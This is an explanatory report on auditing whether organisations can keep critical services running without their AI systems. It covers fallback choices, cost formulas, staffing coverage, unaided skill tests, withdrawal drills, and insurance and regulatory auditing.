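For each service, managers have to decide which work must continue and how long the rest can wait. The imaging department receives 400 scans a day, 100 of them urgent. It might decide to read every urgent scan on the day it arrives and the rest within three days.

Managers also need to decide beforehand how many errors they will accept before they treat an AI system as failed, because a time limit does not cover a system that keeps running but gets worse. In Shelby's example, a model that scores loan applications becomes less and less accurate as the firm attracts a different kind of customer, while every monitor shows the service as available. To detect such a decline, Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the system on new cases from current work. Shelby concedes that this monitoring is much harder when the model belongs to an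 outside supplier, who may change it without notice.

### Choose people, a second system or a planned stop

Human capacity protects against the widest range of failures. It remains available if every AI supplier fails at once, if a regulator orders the system off, or if managers suspect that its answers are wrong. But maintaining it slows some work every week. Suppose AI lets the imaging department's twelve readers handle up to 450 scans a day, or 37.5 each, and they can read 25 each by hand. If every reader works without AI for half a day a week, the department loses 75 of the 250 scans of spare capacity it has over five working days.

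A few years later, better software lets nine readers handle the same 450 scans, or 50 each, but each can now read only 20 by hand. The same half-day of practice now reduces output by 135 scans a week. Because this loss is larger than before, managers who look only at weekly output will be tempted to drop the practice, even though the readers need it more.

A second system can take over the full volume of work within hours if the organisation keeps it ready. It is probably the only fallback worth paying for when people could never do the work fast enough, such as reassigning an airline's crews or checking every card payment. The second system need not use AI. Shelby describes a firm that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model, and suggests maintaining a set of rules as a backup.

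The second system has to be independent of the first, which is hard to achieve. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had faults on the same morning in September 2026. Gan and Gan add that a human reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Before paying for a second system, the organisation should trace that system's model, supplier and computing centre, as it does for the first.

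An organisation can also let the skill lapse and accept that the service will stop. This is reasonable if the work can wait, customers can go elsewhere, or an unpractised person would do more harm than a delay. Gan and Gan argue for holding skill in reserve, but they accept that an organisation may need none when it can safely delay a decision or suspend the service.

The main argument against a planned stop is that it is hard to reverse. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect human capability to return naturally once they remove an AI system, but by then they may lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in human judgement. AccComp's accountants took about two years to improve clearly. Managers who choose a stop should test that the service stops safely and reconsider the choice when more work depends on the service.

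A planned stop is still better than a fallback that exists only on paper. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when the organisation has abandoned the manual process or let it deteriorate but still lists it as protection. Customers and managers then make no other arrangements because they expect people to take over.

Few organisations need the same backup plan for all their work. The imaging department could keep its readers practised enough to read urgent scans without AI, buy a second system for routine scans and let its research projects stop.

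### What a fallback is worth

Let p be the chance of an outage in any year, T its length in days and s the loss that the fallback prevents each day. The fallback is then worth up to

p × T × s

a year. If there is a 20 percent yearly chance of a ten-day outage and the fallback saves $2 million a day, the organisation can justify spending up to $4 million a year on it. If the chance is 5 percent, it can justify $1 million.

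The chance of an outage is usually the least certain of the three numbers. Even if it is 20 percent a year, an organisation has about an 11 percent chance of going ten years without one, so a clean record does not prove that the risk is low. It may be easier to start with the price of the fallback and calculate how likely an outage must be to justify it. A fallback that costs $2.5 million a year is worth buying if the yearly chance of an outage is above 12.5 percent, and managers can discuss whether they think it is.

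The saving should include only what the fallback adds to those the organisation already has. In the first example, a second system that would work in 70 percent of outages would save $2.8 million a year. Once the organisation has that system, trained staff who could save the same $2 million a day would add only $1.2 million a year, because they would be needed only when both systems fail.

Managers may also leave out losses that fall on other people. If the organisation bears only 30 percent of the $2 million, it has a financial reason to spend at most $1.2 million on a fallback that is worth $4 million to everyone together. Gan and Gan find the same effect in their model, where an organisation that bears all the harm from missed errors detects 50 percent of errors when its checker first fails, but one that bears 30 percent of the harm detects only 23 percent.

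A regulator could deal with this by setting a minimum standard. In the same model, requiring that staff always be able to detect at least half of the errors adds nothing to costs for organisations with weak or middling checkers, because their staff can already do this. It adds about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker. A minimum standard also avoids the need to estimate how likely an outage is, but someone still has to decide how high to set it.

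### Count the qualified people on each shift

A staff list overstates how many people can take over a task when the AI is unavailable. The auditor should take the rosters for several ordinary days, nights and weekends, and count the people who were actually at work, had recently shown that they could do the task unaided, and were not also the fallback for another service.

Nuclear power offers one definition of "recently". According to Gan and Gan, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. A similar rule for AI users would have to count hours worked without the AI.

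The table applies the coverage and backlog formulas to the imaging department. In the first audit, twelve readers can each read 25 scans a day without AI. In the second, nine readers can each read 20. The middle columns show the effect of each change alone. Once the AI returns, the department can process 450 scans a day, 50 more than arrive.

| | First audit | Fewer readers only | Slower readers only | Second audit |
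|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers at work | 12 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Scans read by hand, each per day | 25 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Coverage | 75% | 56% | 60% | 45% |
| Backlog after ten days | 1,000 | 1,750 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Days to clear the backlog | 20 | 35 | 32 | 44 |

If practice restored the nine readers' old speed, coverage would rise from 45 to 56 percent. Filling the three lost posts would raise it to 60 percent without any gain in speed. The department would have to do both to get back to 75 percent.

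Coverage also determines how long an outage the department can tolerate. If readers take the 100 urgent scans first, the original twelve have time for 200 of the 300 routine scans that arrive each day, or 67 percent, while the later nine have time for only 80, or 27 percent. Let C be the coverage of routine scans and w the longest acceptable wait. If readers take the routine scans in order, new ones will start to wait too long once the outage has lasted

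w × C / (1 − C)

days. With a limit of three days, the first team can keep within it for six days and the second for about one.

Both teams can read every urgent scan on an average day, but a daily total may not show a shortage of readers at night. If 30 urgent scans arrive overnight and the only reader on duty can read 20, ten patients wait until morning.

### Measure speed and accuracy without AI

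Speed is easy to record, but it means little without accuracy. Auditors need to count false alarms as well as missed errors, because a reader who marks every scan as suspicious never misses anything. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure that combines the two:

d′ = z(share of errors found) − z(share of correct cases wrongly flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve (50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.645). A team that finds 50 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct cases has a d′ of 1.645. So does a team that finds 79 percent but wrongly flags 20 percent. The second team is no more skilled and is just quicker to raise an alarm. In an outage, managers could ask staff to work in this more cautious way, if they have enough people to recheck the additional cases.

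Real errors are often too rare for a test, so Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that has already been verified. The results apply only to the kinds of error planted. The test also has to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, a team whose true detection rate is 50 percent could plausibly score like one that detects anywhere from 31 to 69 percent of errors with the same false-alarm rate. With 400 correct cases, the range narrows to about 38 to 62 percent. A test of that size can distinguish a mediocre team from an excellent one, but cannot measure the skill lost in a few months.

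### Why one doctor's decline can go unseen

A clinic might hope to avoid special tests by watching its ordinary results. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in a doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, the change reported from Poland. It wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall of this size, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, the number of colonoscopies it needs in each period is

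n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 825 before the change and 825 after it.

Few doctors do 825 colonoscopies quickly. *Which is the better polyp detection metric* (MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) simulated doctors based on New Hampshire's colonoscopy register, with a median of 90 procedures a year. At that rate, each period would last about nine years. A clinic that compared one year with the next would have only about a 15 percent chance of noticing the fall. Busier doctors are easier to monitor. The 17 doctors in *Cecal retroflexion is infrequently performed in routine practice* did a median of 482 screening colonoscopies a year, so they would reach 825 in about 21 months. But if they used an AI aid in four out of five procedures, they would need more than eight years to do 825 without it.

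Counting every adenoma, instead of only recording whether the doctor found at least one, gets more information from the same procedures. MacKenzie and colleagues calculated that, with 200 colonoscopies in each period, the chance of noticing a change in the detection rate from 26 to 36 percent was 61 percent. Counting all the adenomas raised that chance to 69 percent, which is too small an improvement to cut a nine-year wait to one year.

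Pooling the results of several doctors shortens the wait much more. Ten doctors who each do 90 procedures a year reach 825 in 11 months, which is enough for the clinic to tell whether the group has declined. The clinic still cannot tell which doctors need practice, and if some improve while others get worse, the average may barely change. The Polish study had to combine the results of 19 doctors, and even then it could not rule out that a change in the patients explained its findings.

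Shrinkage, a more refined form of pooling, moves each doctor's rate towards the group average, and moves it most for doctors with few procedures. This reduces the risk of labelling a doctor as poor because of a few unlucky weeks. With one year of simulated data, MacKenzie and colleagues found that adjusting for differences between patients and then applying shrinkage raised the correlation between the detection rate and doctors' true ability from 0.73 to 0.88. These adjustments make comparisons between doctors fairer, but shrinkage is less useful for finding a decline that all doctors share, because the average declines too. It may also make one doctor's sudden deterioration look smaller than it is.

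### Simulators and test sets

Tests with known answers can produce a result in days. In breast screening, *Look how far we have come* notes that it can take several years to collect enough results to judge one reader. It gives a rate of roughly 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in rich countries. At the lower rate, a reader has to examine 5,000 mammograms to see about 40 cancers.

All breast-screening readers in the UK take a test called PERFORMS. Each set has 60 cases with a high share of difficult cancers, and a new set appears twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*). An employer could measure unaided skill by using such sets with the AI switched off, and could give the same cases to each new group of staff.

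A good test score should also predict good work. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their real-life screening results. Readers who were good at finding cancers in practice scored significantly higher than those who both missed more cancers and recalled more healthy women. This supports using the test to assess groups more than individuals. If 30 of the 60 cases contain cancer and a reader finds 27, the reader's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 98 percent.

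Simulators have the same advantage for tasks that unfold over time, since every operator can face the same failure and nobody gets hurt. As the tests on airline pilots suggested, the scenario should be one the operator has not rehearsed.

In both kinds of test, people know that somebody is watching. The result shows what they can do when they try, so it may miss a decline in everyday attention.

### Run a withdrawal drill

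A drill tests the people, the forms, the authority to switch off and the speed of work together, after the audit has examined each separately. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends that companies using AI agents have operators talk through the manual steps every quarter and carry them out twice a year in a copy of the system that does not serve real customers. AWS gives no evidence for these intervals. The exercises are a sensible way to find missing instructions, but they will not reveal much about coverage because the copy does not have 400 patients' scans arriving each day.

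Before a drill, the auditor should use the staff count and speed tests to predict coverage, and write the prediction down. The auditor should give a result far above the prediction as much attention as one far below it, as managers at a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee discovered.

In June 2003 guards at the Y-12 complex, which stores enriched uranium, defended it against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. They won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two guards had watched the computer simulations of all four attacks the day before the test, and concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

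The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said managers had leaked details of tests since the mid-1980s, replaced less prepared guards with the best ones, and kept six or seven extra armed guards on stand-by. Some guards had reportedly covered the sensors on their laser-tag equipment with tape or mud so that nobody could "kill" them. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and two employees accused of involvement denied it. The company that employed the guards also helped plan the tests, and its fee depended partly on its performance.

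An office could improve its result without breaking any rule by holding the drill on a quiet day and asking its best people to come in. Someone outside the department should therefore choose the date and the scenario. Managers can announce that a drill will happen some time in the next two months, so that they can prepare for it safely but can't arrange the roster around it. According to the inspectors' report, Y-12's contractor had already introduced a "snapshot" rule after learning in late 2000 or 2001 that stand-by guards had taken part in tests. Under this rule, an exercise began with the guards wherever they were at a given moment. An auditor can do the same by using the staff who are on the roster when the start of the drill is announced, including trainees and anyone at lunch.

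Staff should not choose the tasks either. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, ran an experiment with 57 programmers that randomly determined whether they could use AI for each task. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. In a drill, the same behaviour would make coverage look too high because the hardest work would not be counted. The auditor should take cases in the order they arrive and count unfinished ones as failures.

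### Hidden use of other AI tools

People may also keep using AI during the drill, as many participants did in Shen and Tamkin's first trial runs. An employee can open a different chatbot on a phone, or use an assistant built into the email program without thinking of it as AI. Blocking known AI services on the company's network will stop some of this, but not chatbot use over a phone's mobile data.

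A supervised room and unfamiliar cases are probably enough for a short skills test. After a drill with real work, an employer could ask people anonymously which tools they used and promise not to punish anyone for the answer. If a third of them admit to using another chatbot, the drill is still useful, because the organisation learns that its practical fallback is a second AI service that it has neither chosen nor checked for security.

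### Drills that are too short

A two-hour drill mainly tests whether people can start working manually. To estimate how long they can continue, the auditor has to allow for tiredness and dwindling supplies. Suppose the imaging department's twelve readers each manage 25 scans a day for five days by working through their breaks, then slow to 20 as they tire. After ten days the backlog is 1,300 scans, instead of the 1,000 it would have been if they had kept up the initial pace, and it takes 26 days to clear.

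Few organisations will switch off a useful system for ten days as a test, but they can have a few people work without it for that long. If two of the twelve readers work without AI for two weeks, the department's spare capacity falls from 50 scans a day to 25, so no backlog forms. The auditor can compare the two readers' speed and errors in the second week with those in the first. The organisation also needs at least one drill with a whole shift, because a test of two people does not show what happens when everyone needs the same telephone line or senior colleague.

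Supplies and rosters are easier to check. If the department has enough paper forms for six days and can staff every shift for nine, its endurance is six days, no matter how fit its readers are.

### Harm to patients and clients

Withdrawing a useful system can hurt people. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) describes pooled trials in which doctors found advanced growths in the bowel in 12.7 percent of patients with an AI aid and 11.5 percent without one. If those figures apply, doctors would find such growths in two or three fewer patients during a drill of 200 unaided colonoscopies. They would find them in about ten fewer patients during a measurement of 825 unaided procedures, which is enough to detect a six-point fall in the detection rate. The benefit of the aid is uncertain, and a guideline panel in 2025 thought the evidence too weak to recommend for or against it, but the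 clinic should not assume that withdrawing it is harmless.

This is a strong argument for measuring individual skill with recorded cases and keeping drills on patients small. For tasks that involve reading an image or a document, it is also safer to have the reader record an opinion before seeing the AI's result, then allow them to change the decision. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the clinic can measure unaided accuracy every day. Readers who know that the AI will catch their mistakes may look less carefully, so the measurement may be slightly too low. This method is harder to use in colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice.

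If a drill affects real clients, managers should exclude the most urgent cases, keep someone ready to turn the AI back on, and agree beforehand on the error count or queue length at which the drill will stop. A drill that stops early is still useful because it gives a rough estimate of how long the service could have continued without AI.

### Report the results as trends

Few organisations have a standard against which to judge a single audit, so the change between audits is more informative, provided the auditor keeps the cases and conditions similar. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes tracking performance both with and without AI. If both improve, people may be learning from the AI, but if performance improves with AI and declines without it, the organisation is losing its ability to work unaided.

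Managers could easily miss this, as the imaging department shows. Between the two audits, its output with AI stayed at 450 scans a day and output per reader rose from 37.5 to 50, which looks like success by ordinary measures. The fall in coverage from 75 to 45 percent appears only in the figures for unaided work.

The audit should report the error rate alongside coverage, because staff can keep coverage up by working carelessly. Recovery time should include the time spent entering paper records into the computer, which occupied staff at the hospital in Neuss long after its systems returned. Each figure also needs a range. If readers' measured speed could be wrong by a tenth in either direction, coverage reported as 75 percent could be anywhere from about 68 to 83 percent, and a fall to 72 percent at the next audit may be due to chance.

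### Proposals for proving a fallback

Some writers on AI safety want organisations to prove that they could run for 24 to 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits on errors. In a version for chemical plants, operators could switch off the AI without asking anyone when certain conditions arise. They would then have to bring the process under stable manual control within a set time, such as 30 minutes. When the AI returned, it would at first only advise, while people kept control.

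The proposal is useful because it sets a test that an organisation can fail, which a promise of "human oversight" does not. A 24-hour run includes the night shift, and a 72-hour run includes several handovers and some tired staff. The run would also outlast most failures of AI services in 2026, which usually lasted hours.

The length of the test should depend on how long the organisation would need to restore or replace its AI. Hospitals can need downtime procedures for weeks after a cyberattack, so a three-day test would cover only the beginning. The test also needs a minimum level of service, because a plant could otherwise pass by shutting the process down safely and waiting, which would be bad for customers. The chemical plant scenario is hypothetical, and there are no results yet from a plant that has tried it.

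Medical proposals focus more on skill than on time. The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* reports that, after the Polish study, Omer Ahmad of University College London called for guidelines on monitoring performance and for regular practice without AI. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. The society wants doctors to have basic competence in standard procedures before they use AI, and clinics to monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce it.

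This guidance rests on expert opinion, because the group found no prospective studies to base it on. A clinic could follow it by monitoring detection only with the aid switched on, and would then learn nothing about what its doctors can do without the aid. Adding the words "with and without the aid" would mostly fix this, although sample size would still be a problem for small clinics.

Shelby's framework for financial firms is better at finding dependencies on AI than at measuring how well staff can work without it. It sorts dependencies into three groups: those the firm can replace with another model, those it can cover with a slower or manual process, and those with no alternative. It concentrates effort on critical services. Shelby counts a human fallback only if the firm staffs it, keeps its people competent and practises it often enough. The framework does not specify how much work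 the staff must be able to do or how to test them, and Shelby acknowledges that its categories are matters of judgement. Gan and Gan supply the missing measurements, but they too describe their method as a set of proposed questions, not a validated checklist.

A practical audit could combine Shelby's list of dependencies, Gan and Gan's tests of accuracy, and a timed drill whose length depends on the service. Researchers could test this audit by giving AI to different teams in random order and measuring their unaided skill before and after. Gan and Gan recommend this design for studying how automation affects skill. Until researchers have tested the audit, an organisation should treat a good result as a reason for moderate confidence.

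### Who could audit and what to publish

An internal audit team knows the work and can visit a night shift without much notice, but it reports to the managers who cut the staff. Regulators are more independent and can demand access, though they rarely have enough inspectors to watch many drills. Hospitals or utilities could audit one another, which would be cheap and bring in auditors who can recognise a rehearsed drill, but those auditors might be lenient if they expect to be audited in return.

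In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) analyses professional firms that promise to compensate clients for their AI's mistakes. A firm whose staff can still catch those mistakes expects to pay less often, so a promise of generous compensation can be a sign of skill. Insurers have money at stake because they cover much of this compensation, and they can inspect training logs, drill records and rosters that clients never see.

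In Bauer's model, inspecting a firm's staff matters more than the insurer's wealth. If an insurer offers more cover without inspecting the staff, the promise does not separate skilled firms from unskilled ones on a wider range of jobs. If the insurer charges the whole profession one rate, skilled firms also subsidise the others and keep only 49 percent of the gain from proving their skill, compared with 97 percent under a full audit.

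These results come from a mathematical model, and insurers may not want to do the audits. Bauer notes that clients benefit from an audit without paying the insurer for it, which gives the insurer a reason to inspect too little. Some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026, and an insurer has no reason to inspect a risk it has excluded. Logs and rosters are also only documents, so an insurer that wanted to check coverage would have to watch a drill.

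Publishing the results would help clients and patients directly. Bauer finds that the more of an audit's findings reach clients, the less a firm needs its costly promise to prove its skill. A useful public summary would give coverage and error rates with their ranges, the minimum service, the endurance, the recovery time, the date and length of the last drill, whether it ended early, how many people took part, and who chose them.

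Some details should go only to the regulator. An attacker could use the name of a shared supplier or the hours when only one person is on duty, and a criminal who knows that a hospital can last only two days will probably demand a higher ransom. An AI supplier could also use evidence of low coverage when renegotiating its prices. Regulators could reduce both risks by publishing the range for a whole sector each year and telling each organisation privately where it stands.
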